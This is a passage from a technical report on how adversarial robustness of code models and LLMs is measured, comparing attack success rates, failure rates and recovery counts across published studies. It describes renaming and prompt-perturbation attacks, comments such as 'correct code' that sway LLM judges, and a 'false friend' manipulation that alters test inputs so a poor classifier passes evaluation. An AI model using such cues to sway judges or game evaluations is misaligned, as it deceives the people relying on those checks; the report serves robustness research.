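In program repair, the model receives a faulty program and must fix it. This program should fail some of its tests, so the usual check on the attacker's edits needs changing. If the edited program passes every test, the edit has removed the bug, leaving nothing to repair. If it fails extra tests, the edit has probably added another bug.

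An altered program should therefore fail the same tests as the original. Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair*, apply this rule in a tool that looks for contradictions in a model's explanation of a bug. They create some variants that should keep the bug, which must fail the same tests as the original program, and others that should change it, which must fail different tests. They discard any variant that does neither.

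To count as correct, a model's repair has to pass the whole test suite. In *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026) prompted seven models ten times with each original bug and ten times with an altered version. A prompt succeeded if at least one suggested patch compiled and passed all the tests. To isolate the effect of the changes, they limited the main comparison to "solvable" bugs, which the model had fixed in at least one of the ten original prompts.

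This is a much looser standard than requiring a model to pass a task on its only attempt, because a bug counts as solvable even if the model failed nine times out of ten. The number of solvable bugs in Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, ranged from 409 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 36 for StarCoder2. On those 36, StarCoder2's average success rate was only 13.89% before any change and fell to 6.11% afterwards.

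The filter can produce part of such a drop. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of fixing a certain kind of bug on any prompt, and the alterations make no difference. In ten prompts it will fix about 65% of these bugs at least once, and only those count as solvable. Its average success rate on the original code for these bugs will be 15.4%, because the filter has removed the bugs it failed to fix in all ten prompts. On the altered code, where no filter applies, the rate will be 10% (calculated here), so the model will appear to have lost about a third of its ability.

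Such luck matters most for weak models like StarCoder2, and it can't explain the most striking results of De Koning and colleagues. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, fixed a bug called Jsoup-15 on all ten original prompts and on none of the ten altered ones. Running a second set of ten prompts on the unaltered code would show how much of the average drop comes from the selection.

*HEJ-Robust* (2026) avoids this problem by not filtering on the model's success. Rabbi and Yang gave five repair models ten attempts at each bug and compared the share of bugs each model fixed before and after each kind of change. Renaming a local variable reduced CodeT5-base's share from 24.81% to 12.28%. But these figures show only the net effect. PLBART-base's share rose from 17.86% to 18.69% after a parameter was renamed, which could mean that the renaming broke almost no repairs, or that it broke several and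 made slightly more new ones possible.

### What researchers use when there are no tests

Researchers check a classifier's outputs against labels rather than tests. When generated text or code has no test suite, they often compare it with a reference answer. The strictest comparison requires an exact match, which rejects any correct program that differs from the reference. In the translation study by Yang, Zhou and colleagues, CodeT5 matched the reference exactly on 27% of the Java functions, while 76% of its translations passed the tests. Filtering by exact match would have cut the eligible functions from 152 to 54 (calculated here). It would also make the attack look too strong, since a translation that changed only a variable name would count as broken.

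Text overlap is a looser standard, but it tracks correctness poorly. On the same translations, NatGen scored slightly higher than CodeT5 on BLEU, a common measure of overlap (84.36 to 83.30), but CodeT5 scored higher on the tests (76% to 73.5%). Rabbi and Yang found a wider gap between overlap and correctness with CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU designed for code. When renaming local variables halved the share of bugs that CodeT5-base fixed, its CodeBLEU score fell only from 82.02 to 81.58. A study that relied on overlap would have shown almost no effect, because a program can be nearly identical to the right answer and still be wrong.

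To check whether code is secure, researchers sometimes use static analysis, which searches the code for known dangerous patterns without running it. It can miss many vulnerabilities. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an evaluation of code written by GitHub Copilot in which the analyser CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples and human reviewers found it in 73.84%. If a study used static analysis to choose its eligible tasks, many of the programs it accepted as secure would already be vulnerable, so the attack could not turn them from secure to vulnerable.

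For the two tasks where Duan and colleagues couldn't run the programs, they instead checked the attacker's edits using their inspection rules, a similarity score and human judgement. Twelve people rated 330 pairs of original and altered programs, including pairs from rival attacks, for how natural and how similar they looked. These ratings are reasonable evidence that a programmer wouldn't find the edits strange, but weak evidence that the code still does the same thing. The `derivative` functions above, for example, look almost the same but give different answers.

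### One failed test or all of them

Under the usual rule, a program counts as correct only if it passes every test in the suite. This hides how much damage an attack does. Suppose each task has ten tests. An attack that takes a program from ten passes to nine counts as a success, while one that takes another program from nine passes to zero is not counted, because that program already failed a test and its task was excluded. The share of tests passed would fall by 10 percentage points in the first case and 90 in the second.

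An all-or-nothing rule puts programs that are only slightly wrong in the same category as ones that don't run at all. Many programs written by attacked models are only slightly wrong. Štorek and colleagues found that for 48.72% of HumanEval+ tasks and 22.64% of MBPP+ tasks, at least one of the attacked models wrote a faulty program that still passed more than 90% of the tests. On 22 tasks, the program written by Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B failed only one test.

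The share of tests passed is not a better definition of success than passing every test. A faulty program that passes 95% of its tests may be more dangerous than one that crashes, since a developer is more likely to accept it. The share also depends on the choice of tests. If nine out of ten tests use ordinary inputs and one uses an empty list, a program that fails only on empty lists scores 90%, however often empty lists occur in real use. In program repair, the measure can be nearly useless because the faulty program may already pass most of its tests before any repair.

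Requiring code to pass every test is therefore a sensible rule for deciding which tasks are eligible and which attacks succeed, as long as the study also reports how many tests the broken programs failed. Štorek and colleagues chart, for each model, the number of tasks on which the faulty program failed at most one test, at most two, and so on up to eleven. Reporting these counts requires no extra experiments if researchers run the whole suite instead of stopping at the first failure.

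## How does keeping only correct inputs change the reported success rate?

The attack success rate is lower than the failure rate under attack by an amount that depends only on the success rate and the model's clean accuracy. A reader who knows the clean accuracy can therefore convert either rate into the other.

### Converting between the rates

In the earlier experiment on 100 inputs, the model got 80 right before the attack. The attack broke 37.5% of those, and the other 62.5%, or 50 inputs, stayed right. Robust accuracy is therefore clean accuracy multiplied by the share of right answers that survive:

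r = a(1 − s)

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the same equation for image classifiers. Rearranging it gives the success rate, and subtracting robust accuracy from one gives the failure rate under attack:

s = 1 − r/a

failure rate = 1 − r = 1 − a + as

Here 1 − a is the share of inputs that were wrong from the start, and as is the share that the attack broke.

Subtracting s from the failure rate shows how far apart the two figures are:

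(1 − a + as) − s = (1 − a)(1 − s)

In the example, the gap is 20% × 62.5% = 12.5 percentage points, the difference between 37.5% and 50%. The gap is small if either factor is close to zero. If the model is nearly always right, there is almost nothing to discard. If the attack nearly always works, nearly all the eligible inputs fail, so including the discarded ones, which all count as failures, barely changes the average.

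Published results for CodeBERT classifiers illustrate both cases. Yang and colleagues used their renaming attack, ALERT, on a duplicate-code classifier and a vulnerability classifier. Duan and colleagues used Strike on a vulnerability classifier with the same published accuracy. The last two columns were calculated for this report.

| Attack and task | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Failure rate | Gap in points |
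|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT, duplicate code | 96.97% | 27.79% | 30.0% | 2.2 |
| ALERT, vulnerabilities | 63.76% | 53.62% | 70.4% | 16.8 |
| Strike, vulnerabilities | 63.76% | 98.88% | 99.3% | 0.4 |

For a given accuracy, the gap between the attack success rate and the failure rate is widest when the attack never works. If a classifier is right on 64% of inputs and resists every attack, the attack success rate is 0% but the failure rate over all inputs is 36%. The choice of denominator therefore matters more when a paper reports a strong defence than when it reports a strong attack.

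Switching from success rate to failure rate can't change which of two attacks looks stronger against the same model, because the failure rate always rises with the success rate s. It only shrinks the difference between them, multiplying it by the model's clean accuracy. In the table, Strike's lead over ALERT is 45 points by success rate and 29 by failure rate.

### Two conditions on the formulas

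The formulas are exact only if r counts inputs that the model gets right both before and under attack. Plain accuracy on the altered inputs also counts recoveries, which are inputs the model gets wrong before the attack but right under it. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) had no originals for some of their altered pictures, so they estimated the success rate from plain accuracy on the altered pictures and on a similar set of ordinary pictures. They checked this shortcut on 36 image classifiers and 19 attacks for which they did have the originals. The estimate was 3.09 percentage points too low on average, though it ranked the classifiers consistently. If a share ρ of all inputs recovers, the shortcut gives s − ρ/a. For a classifier with 80% accuracy, an error of 3.09 points would mean that about 2.5% of the pictures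 had recovered (calculated here).

The formula r = a(1 − s) also requires a success rate measured over every correctly classified input. Yang and colleagues calculate ALERT's rate only over correctly classified functions with at least one local variable, because ALERT has nothing to rename in the others. The others always survive the attack, so the formula underestimates the classifier's robust accuracy. If a tenth of the correctly classified functions had no local variable, the vulnerability classifier's robust accuracy would be 33.0%, not 29.6% (calculated here). The table's failure rates for ALERT are therefore upper estimates.

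### Natural error and boundary error

Researchers who train robust image classifiers often split the failure rate in the same way. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from the robust error, which is the failure rate against an attacker who finds every permitted change that works. They divide it into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

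Natural error is the share of inputs that the model gets wrong without an attack, or 1 − a. Boundary error corresponds to a × s, and is the share that the model gets right but that a permitted change can push across the nearby decision boundary, where its answer switches. Real attacks miss some of the changes that would work, so a measured value of a × s is a lower bound on the boundary error.

In the example with 100 inputs, the boundary error is 30%. It can be added to the 20% natural error because both are shares of all inputs. The 37.5% success rate is a share of only the inputs the model gets right, so adding it to the natural error gives a meaningless 57.5%.

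Zhang and colleagues also give an example in which the success rate takes its most extreme values. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into stripes of width ε whose correct labels alternate between positive and negative. The attacker may move an input by up to ε, which is always enough to reach the next stripe. The success rates below follow from their figures.

| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error | Attack success rate |
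|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows every stripe | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always answers "positive" | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

The second classifier gets a perfect score on attack success because it ignores its input. Robust accuracy also ranks it higher, by 50% to 0%, but shows that it is wrong half the time. The example penalizes the first classifier for correct answers. When an attacker moves a number into the next stripe, the correct label changes, and the classifier correctly changes its answer. Robust error still counts this as a failure because it follows the corrupted-instance definition.

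The split led to a training method, TRADES, which minimises the sum of two terms. One term rewards accuracy, and the other penalises the model if its output changes when an input moves within the permitted distance. Training on the striped line tends towards the classifier that labels every stripe correctly when almost all the weight is on accuracy, and towards the one that always answers "positive" when almost all the weight is on stability.

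The boundary error covers only inputs the model gets right, but the stability term in TRADES applies to all inputs. Zhang and colleagues replaced the boundary error with an upper bound that they could minimise and that doesn't depend on the correct label. TRADES therefore also stabilises wrong answers. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) points out this weakness. MART, a method that came after TRADES, treats correctly and wrongly classified inputs separately.

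### When two models change places

Success rate and robust accuracy ranked the two text classifiers from Morris and colleagues in opposite orders. Round numbers make it easier to see when this happens. Suppose a researcher attacks two models on 100 inputs each:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the attack | 90 | 60 |
| Broken by the attack | 45 | 24 |
| Right before and under attack | 45 | 36 |
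| Attack success rate | 50% | 40% |
| Robust accuracy | 45% | 36% |
| Failure rate under attack | 55% | 64% |

Model B has the lower attack success rate, meaning that attacks overturn a smaller share of its correct answers, but Model A has the higher robust accuracy, meaning that it answers correctly more often under attack. As with the text classifiers, someone choosing a model to use should go by robust accuracy and pick A.

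To match A under attack, B would have to keep 45 of its 60 right answers, which means a success rate of 25%. More generally, A has the higher robust accuracy whenever

a(A) / a(B) > (1 − s(B)) / (1 − s(A))

Model A classifies 90% of clean inputs correctly and model B classifies 60%, so A's accuracy is 1.5 times B's. Under attack, 50% of A's correct answers survive and 60% of B's do, so B's survival rate is 1.2 times A's. Because A's advantage is larger, A is still correct on more of the full test set under attack, 45% compared with 36%. If B's clean accuracy were below 45%, it could not catch up even if no attack ever worked on it.

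A change to a model can also lower the attack success rate without raising robust accuracy. In the original experiment, the attack broke 30 of the model's 80 right answers. Suppose the researcher retrains the model, and the only change is that it now gets those 30 inputs wrong before any attack. The attack success rate falls from 37.5% to 0%, but robust accuracy is still 50%. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, all of the boundary error has become natural error.

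The attack success rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose the original model learns to handle 10 of the 20 inputs it used to get wrong, and the attack breaks 8 of those 10. Robust accuracy rises from 50% to 52%, but the success rate also rises, from 37.5% to 42.2%, because the attack breaks a larger share of the newly correct inputs than of the old ones. A developer who judged models only by the success rate would reject this improvement and accept the useless retraining.

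### What is the percentage a share of?

Papers were still using different denominators in 2026, so a reader has to check which one applies before converting a published figure. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026) computes attack success rate over the inputs that each defended model gets right. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) uses "attack success rate" to mean the failure rate.

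Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that many claims about which system is safer, or which attack works better, rest on success rates that aren't comparable. Their running example is jailbreaking, in which an attacker gets a language model to break its rules, but success rates for ordinary classifiers also aren't comparable when their denominators differ.

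Counting inputs the model already got wrong also distorts ratios between success rates. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* studies transfer attacks, in which the attacker prepares altered inputs on one model and tries them on another. To account for the target's robustness, it divides the transfer attack's success rate by that of an attack prepared directly on the target. Suppose the target has 60% clean accuracy, and the direct attack breaks 50% of its right answers while the transfer attack breaks 10%. The ratio is one fifth. If the 40% of inputs the target already got wrong also count as successes, the rates become 70% and 46%, and the ratio rises to about two thirds.

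### A defence that cuts attack success from 47% to 9%

The effect on a real defence can be large. *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents ENBECOME, which protects code classifiers without retraining them. It makes 100 copies of each function, changes random characters in most of the names in each copy, and returns the classifier's most common answer. These changes usually undo the effect of a name that an attacker has chosen carefully. In a test on 1,000 functions, ENBECOME lowered the ALERT attack's success rate against a vulnerability classifier from 47.0% to 8.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 64.3% to 62.9%.

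The success rates that Han and colleagues report must leave out functions the classifier already got wrong, although their printed formula divides by the number of altered functions, one for every function in the test set. Taken literally, that formula gives the failure rate. But they report a rate of 8.8% for the defended classifier, which gets 37.1% of functions wrong with no attack. If 8.8% were the failure rate, the attack would have corrected most of the classifier's mistakes. Without the defence, one attack's reported success rate is 36.12%, which is lower than the 38.14% of functions the classifier gets wrong before any attack. Yang and colleagues, whose metrics Han and colleagues say they follow, also leave these functions out.

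If each rate covers the functions that the version under test originally got right, the 1,000 functions divide up as follows (calculated here):

| | Undefended | With ENBECOME |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before the attack | 357 | 371 |
| Broken by the attack | 302 | 55 |
| Right before and under attack | 341 | 574 |
| Attack success rate | 47.0% | 8.8% |
| Failure rate under attack | 65.9% | 42.6% |

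With ENBECOME, the attack success rate falls by about four fifths, while the failure rate falls by about a third. ENBECOME is still a good defence, since the classifier gets 233 more functions right under attack. But it protects only answers that were already right, and 87% of the remaining failures are mistakes the classifier makes without any attack. If the 8.8% instead covers the functions the undefended classifier got right, the failure rate with ENBECOME is about 41%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

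A user may also want to know whether the defence is worth its cost in accuracy when most inputs are harmless. If an attacker alters a share p of the inputs, the overall share of right answers is

(1 − p)a + pr = a(1 − ps)

With the figures above, ENBECOME gives more right answers once p exceeds about 6% (calculated here). Below that, the small loss of clean accuracy outweighs the protection. This threshold can't be calculated from the success rate or the failure rate without also knowing clean accuracy.

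The same conversion narrows ENBECOME's lead over other defences. Averaged over three attacks on vulnerability detection, the attack success rate against ENBECOME is 12 points lower than against RoPGen, a defence that requires retraining, but the failure rate is only about 6.5 points lower (calculated here).

Han and colleagues also applied ENBECOME to two larger language models, and their results show a small reversal like that of models A and B. With the defence, CodeLlama has the lower attack success rate (28.65% against 30.04% for StarCoder), but StarCoder has the higher robust accuracy (34.3% against 32.6%, calculated here) because its clean accuracy is higher (49.01% against 45.75%). The differences are too small to show that either model is better, and on unaltered code both models do about as well as random guessing between the two possible answers.

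### A success rate near 100%

In the tests by Duan and colleagues, keeping only correct inputs barely changes Strike's reported success rate. Including the 990 functions that CodeBERT had misclassified raises the rate only from 98.88% to 99.3% (calculated here).

CodeBERT was wrong on 36% of the functions before Strike changed them, but readers can't tell this from either 98.88% or 99.3% alone. If Strike had the same success rate against a classifier with 95% clean accuracy, the overall failure rate would be about 98.9%, almost the same as CodeBERT's, but Strike would have caused about 2,566 errors instead of 1,722 (calculated here). To work out what share of the errors Strike caused, readers need the clean accuracy or the number of eligible functions, and Duan and colleagues report both.

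### Percentage points lost

A researcher could also avoid the filter by subtracting robust accuracy from clean accuracy, as in the method by Suggala and colleagues. The difference is how many percentage points the attack takes off accuracy, and it equals *as*, the measured version of boundary error. The results from Štorek and colleagues show how this difference can mislead.

The table gives the results of the XOXO attack on HumanEval+, from lowest to highest success rate. The last two columns were calculated for this report.

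| Model | Pass@1 before | Attack success rate | Pass rate left | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 87.20% | 50.63% | 43.1% | 44.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 79.88% | 76.03% | 19.1% | 60.7 |
| Codestral 22B | 75.00% | 78.70% | 16.0% | 59.0 |
| GPT 4.1 | 80.49% | 81.82% | 14.6% | 65.9 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 70.73% | 85.69% | 10.1% | 60.6 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 67.07% | 90.73% | 6.2% | 60.9 |
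| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 70.73% | 92.00% | 5.7% | 65.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.61% | 97.11% | 1.5% | 49.1 |

Claude's figures come from a weaker, unguided search because its interface doesn't provide the probabilities that the guided search needs. The guided search might have broken more of Claude's programs.

The eight models rank in the same order by pass rate after the attack as by attack success rate. The two rankings can differ, as models A and B show, but they match here because the models vary far more in the share of correct answers that survive the attack than in pass@1 before it. The surviving share ranges from 2.9% for Llama to 49.4% for the larger Qwen model, a factor of 17, while pass@1 before the attack varies by a factor of only 1.7.

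The two measures agree less well on the security tasks from CWEval. The attack success rate was 40% for Claude and 50% for GPT 4.1, and their pass rates before the attack were 40% and 48%. These percentages fit a set of 25 tasks, which would mean that the attack succeeded on 4 of Claude's 10 eligible tasks and 6 of GPT 4.1's 12 (calculated here). That would leave 6 eligible tasks for each model, or 24% of the total, on which the attack did not succeed. The models may still have written programs that didn't work for some of those tasks, since an attack counts as successful here only if the program works but is insecure.

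Ranking the models by points lost on HumanEval+ gives a very different order. Llama 3.1 8B comes out as the second most robust of the eight models because it lost 49 points, while Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B lost 61. But under attack, Llama still solved only about 2 of the 83 tasks it had originally solved, while Qwen still solved about 31 of 131. Llama lost fewer points because it started at 50.61% and so couldn't lose more than 50.61 points.

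The filtered rate avoids this mistake by dividing by each model's accuracy before the attack. Robust accuracy avoids it too, so these results favour the filtered rate over the drop in percentage points, but not over robust accuracy. The drop is even more misleading on MBPP+, the other set of programming tasks. Llama lost about 44 points there and DeepSeek Coder 6.7B about 47, the smallest losses after GPT 4.1's, yet the attack broke more than 99.8% of the programs each had written correctly.

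## What goes unseen when wrongly handled inputs are left out?

A study that tests edits only on inputs the model already gets right can't detect recoveries, in which an edit turns a wrong answer right.

Suppose a researcher makes one fixed change to every input, such as replacing each variable name with a placeholder. If g is the share of originally wrong inputs that recover, then

accuracy after the change = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)g

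The first term covers the right answers that survive, and the second covers the recoveries. With 100 inputs, a clean accuracy of 60%, an attack success rate of 20% and a recovery rate of 25%, the results are:

| Before the change | After the change | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 48 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30 |

Renaming turns 12 of the 60 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right, so accuracy falls only from 60% to 58%. The two-point fall doesn't show that the result changed on 22 inputs. The success rate of 20% counts only the 12 losses, so it overstates the overall effect on a developer who adopts the placeholders, who would have 58 right answers instead of 60.

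The net effect also depends on the model's starting accuracy, a. Accuracy rises when a is below g/(s + g), which is about 56% here. With the same s and g, a model that starts at 40% would rise to 47%, while one that starts at 90% would fall to 74.5%.

If an attacker searches for the worst case and may leave the input unchanged, an input the model already gets wrong counts as a failure even if every edit would correct it. Recoveries then drop out of the formula, because g is zero by definition and only a(1 − s) remains. *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2020) uses this worst-case definition of adversarial risk.

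### ReCode's three measures

If a study tests only altered versions of each input, its score can be affected by recoveries, where a model gets the original input wrong but an altered version right. *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for code generators, tests models this way, with more than 30 kinds of edit to a prompt's task description, function name, code syntax or layout. The edits are random and don't depend on the model's answers.

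For each prompt and each kind of edit, Wang and colleagues create v altered versions, five in their main experiments. (They call this number s, which already means attack success rate here.) When the model writes one program per prompt, their three measures are:

- Robust Pass: the share of tasks for which the model's programs are correct on all v altered versions.
- Robust Drop: (pass@1 − Robust Pass) / pass@1.
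- Robust Relative: (broken tasks + recovered tasks) / all tasks. A broken task is one the model solves from the original prompt but fails on at least one altered version. A recovered task is one it fails at first but solves on at least one altered version.

The measures also work when the model writes n programs for each version and may submit k of them. Let c be the number of positions from 1 to n at which the programs for all v versions are correct. Robust Pass is then the average over tasks of

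1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. Robust Drop compares this with the ordinary pass@k. Robust Relative adds two terms of the same form, with c replaced by the number of broken programs in one and the number of recovered programs in the other.

All three measures can count recoveries. Robust Pass ignores the result on the original prompt, so it includes a task the model failed at first if the model then solves every altered version. These recoveries raise Robust Pass and lower Robust Drop. If h is the share of originally failed tasks that recover on every version, then

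Robust Drop = s − (1 − a)h/a

Robust Drop equals the attack success rate only if no task that the model originally failed passes in every altered version. The translation study by Yang, Zhou and colleagues guaranteed this by counting a function as a failure whenever the model mistranslated its original version.

Robust Relative counts a recovery as a sign of instability, so the same recovery can improve a model's Robust Drop and worsen its Robust Relative. In the example with 100 inputs and one altered version of each, Robust Drop is 3.3% and Robust Relative is 22%.

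Wang and colleagues say that recoveries can "(arguably)" count as non-robust behaviour, and recommend reporting all three measures. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) counts recoveries as non-robust behaviour without that qualifier.

Recoveries were common in the original experiments. CodeGen-16B-mono solved 50 of the 164 HumanEval tasks from the original prompts, and 21 under every edit to the task description. Robust Relative, the share of tasks whose result changed in either direction under at least one edit, was 35.37%, or 58 tasks. There were ten kinds of edit with five versions each, so the model probably didn't solve any task under every edit that it had first failed. If so, the edits made it fail 29 tasks it had solved and solve 29 it had failed, each in at least one version (calculated here).

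In this test, CodeGen-16B-mono has the best Robust Pass, the smaller CodeGen-2B-mono has the best Robust Drop, and GPT-J has the best Robust Relative. GPT-J's Robust Relative deserves little weight because GPT-J solved only 20 tasks from the original prompts and failed most of the others under every edit. A model that failed every task every time would have a perfect Robust Relative of 0%.

Some later studies give only net figures. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports Robust Pass and Robust Drop in its main results but not Robust Relative. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) uses "relative degradation", the fall in pass@k divided by the original pass@k, and interprets zero as no loss of performance.

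Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2025) show in *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* that a net loss of zero can hide many changes. When they changed characters in function names, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a Robust Drop of 0% on HumanEval, but its Robust Relative, which counts changes in both directions, was 7.32%. They altered each prompt once, so the edit must have broken six tasks and fixed six others. One way of renaming variables also gave a drop of 0% on MBPP, where it broke 64 tasks and fixed 64. Both pairs of counts are this report's calculations.

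### Edits that raise scores

Some edits fix more tasks than they break. Liu and colleagues describe Robust Drop as ranging from 0 to 1, but their tables contain negative values. One is −196.77%, for CodeLlama-7b after a change to the tabs and spaces in HumanEval prompts. The model solved 31 of 164 tasks before the change and 92 after it. Based on Robust Relative, 69 results changed, so 65 tasks went from failing to passing and four went from passing to failing (calculated here).

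A study that kept only the 31 eligible tasks would have reported a 12.9% attack success rate for an edit that tripled the number of solved tasks. Something in the original layout was probably interfering with the model or the scoring. The filter would have hidden this fault by discarding the 133 tasks where it could show up.

Changes in wording can help too. Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *EVALOOOP*, rewrote prompts in capital letters, with labelled sections, or with wordier instructions. All three changes raised Codestral-22B's pass@1 on MBPP Plus, and labelled sections raised it most, from 60.7% to 70.6%. Most of the 13 models tested changed little, which the researchers take as evidence of resilience. But they compare only pass rates before and after, which can't show whether gains on some problems cancelled out losses on others.

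Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, counted changes from correct to incorrect code and from incorrect to correct. They tested ten models on HumanEval and on LiveCodeBench, a harder set of programming-competition problems with longer descriptions. One of their edits removes a requirement, so it doesn't preserve the task's meaning. Another uses vaguer words and renames functions and variables but keeps every stated constraint. The table combines all ten models' results for this second edit. Its accuracies and rates were calculated for this report from the published pass rates and counts.

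| | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73.1% | 24.4% |
| Right answers that became wrong | 195 | 430 |
| Wrong answers that became right | 79 | 411 |
| Attack success rate | 16.3% | 16.7% |
| Recovery rate | 17.9% | 5.2% |
| Change in accuracy | −7.1 points | −0.2 points |

Akli and colleagues recognise that gains and losses cancel on LiveCodeBench, but still conclude that its richer descriptions make models more robust, because they repeat information in several places. The success rates don't support this for the vaguer wording, which overturned about one in six right answers on both benchmarks. Accuracy held steady on LiveCodeBench mainly because the models began with so many wrong answers that even a low recovery rate offset the losses. If they had started at 73.1% there too, with the same rates of loss and recovery, accuracy would have fallen by about 11 points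 (calculated here).

For one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the vaguer wording raised pass@1 on LiveCodeBench from 20.5% to 22.2%. The model solved 52 tasks it had failed with the original wording and failed 35 it had solved. Akli and colleagues examined the 52 newly solved tasks and attributed 14 to new variable names that stopped the model from reproducing a memorised but wrong solution.

They also found 69 tasks that recovered for at least two models, which they take as a sign that the original wording was misleading. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because about 58 tasks would have recovered for two or more models if each model's recoveries had fallen at random among the 1,055 tasks (calculated here).

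### Language models that judge code

A recovery doesn't always mean the model reasoned better. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked language models whether programs solved a given problem. They used 200 problems in each of five programming languages, each with one correct and one incorrect program. They then added cues that didn't affect what the programs did, such as a comment reading "correct code" or comments that misdescribed the task.

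The table shows how often two of the judges were right about the Python programs. The last column was calculated for this report.

| Judge and cue | Correct programs | Incorrect programs | All programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no cue | 84.7% | 63.1% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o, "correct code" | 92.2% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o, wrong task description | 60.5% | 82.5% | 71.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no cue | 49.0% | 83.5% | 66.3% |
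| Llama 3.1 70B, "correct code" | 83.3% | 58.1% | 70.7% |

The comment "correct code" made both judges accept more programs, whether or not the programs worked. The comment would therefore seem helpful in a test of only correct programs and harmful in a test of only incorrect ones. The wrong task description made GPT-4o accept fewer programs, but its overall accuracy ended up almost the same.

Keeping only the programs a judge classifies correctly doesn't solve this problem. For Llama, the eligible inputs would be 98 correct programs and 167 incorrect ones. The comment reversed the verdict on at least 51 of the incorrect programs, so the attack success rate would be at least 19% of the 265 eligible inputs. The filter would discard the 102 correct programs that Llama had rejected, although the comment led it to accept at least 68 of them (calculated here). The comment would therefore look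 like a successful attack by the filtered rate, even though it looks like an improvement by overall accuracy. Results for both correct and incorrect programs are needed to show that Llama was leaning towards answering "correct".

Renaming variables can have a similar effect. When Moon and colleagues replaced variable names in Python programs with strings of 24 random letters, Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy rose from 79.7% to 84.3% on correct programs and fell from 63.5% to 51.8% on incorrect ones. Asking the judge to write test cases first didn't remove the bias.

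### Do the losses outweigh the gains?

In the example with 100 inputs, the change broke 12 answers and fixed 10. McNemar's test checks whether chance could easily produce a difference this large between the two counts. It suits paired results, such as those in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), where every model attempts the same 164 problems under each condition.

The test uses only the 22 answers that changed. If the edit were equally likely to break or fix an answer, each change would be like a coin toss. The exact two-sided p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 10:

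p = 2 × P(X ≥ 12) ≈ 0.83

where X is the number of heads in 22 fair tosses. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about 83% of the time, so the result gives no evidence that the edit raises or lowers accuracy overall.

A high p-value from McNemar's test doesn't show that a model is stable. The test uses only the results that changed, so 22 changes split the same way give the same p-value whether the study had 22 inputs or 10,000. In the LiveCodeBench results from Akli and colleagues, vaguer wording made the OpenAI model they tested fail 62 tasks it had solved and solve 62 it had failed. McNemar's test gives p = 1 (calculated here), the highest possible value, even though 124 results changed.

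A few changes can give a much lower p-value if most of them go in the same direction. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates the test with two methods tried on 20 problems. The second method fixes eight of the first one's errors and introduces one new error. The p-value is about 0.04 (calculated here), although both methods get the same result on the other 11 problems.

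To judge how unstable a model is, readers need to know how many outputs change from right to wrong when the inputs are edited, how many change from wrong to right, and how many would change through random variation without any edit.

### Does an attacker gain anything from recoveries?

Leaving out recoveries doesn't matter for security if the attacker wants only errors and can choose a separate edit, or none, for each input. Such an attacker has no reason to alter an input the model already gets wrong, and would abandon an edit that corrected it.

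The reply is weaker when one edit affects many inputs. Štorek and colleagues studied an attacker who changes code that an AI assistant may include in many developers' requests. A renaming that breaks 12 tasks and fixes 10 would be of little use to that attacker. The reply also doesn't apply when nobody is attacking, such as when a team reformats its code or adopts a new naming style. The team would want to know both the net effect and how many results changed.

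Someone may also want recoveries in order to hide a model's faults. Tao and colleagues describe a "false friend" who alters test images so that a poor classifier passes its evaluation. They took a classifier trained on randomly labelled pictures, which classified only 9.8% of ordinary test images correctly, and raised its accuracy to 100% by changing each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. A robustness test restricted to inputs the model already gets right would miss this manipulation, because it works only on inputs the model gets wrong.

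Developers can use recoveries for legitimate purposes too. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) reports that varying the source code before translating it from C to Rust improved GPT-4o mini's pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, by up to 9%. *From Failing to Passing* (2026) looks for prompt rewrites that lead models to correct programs. A filtered robustness study does little to help find such rewrites, because it discards the tasks developers most want to fix.

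## Can two models be compared when each is attacked on its own set of inputs?

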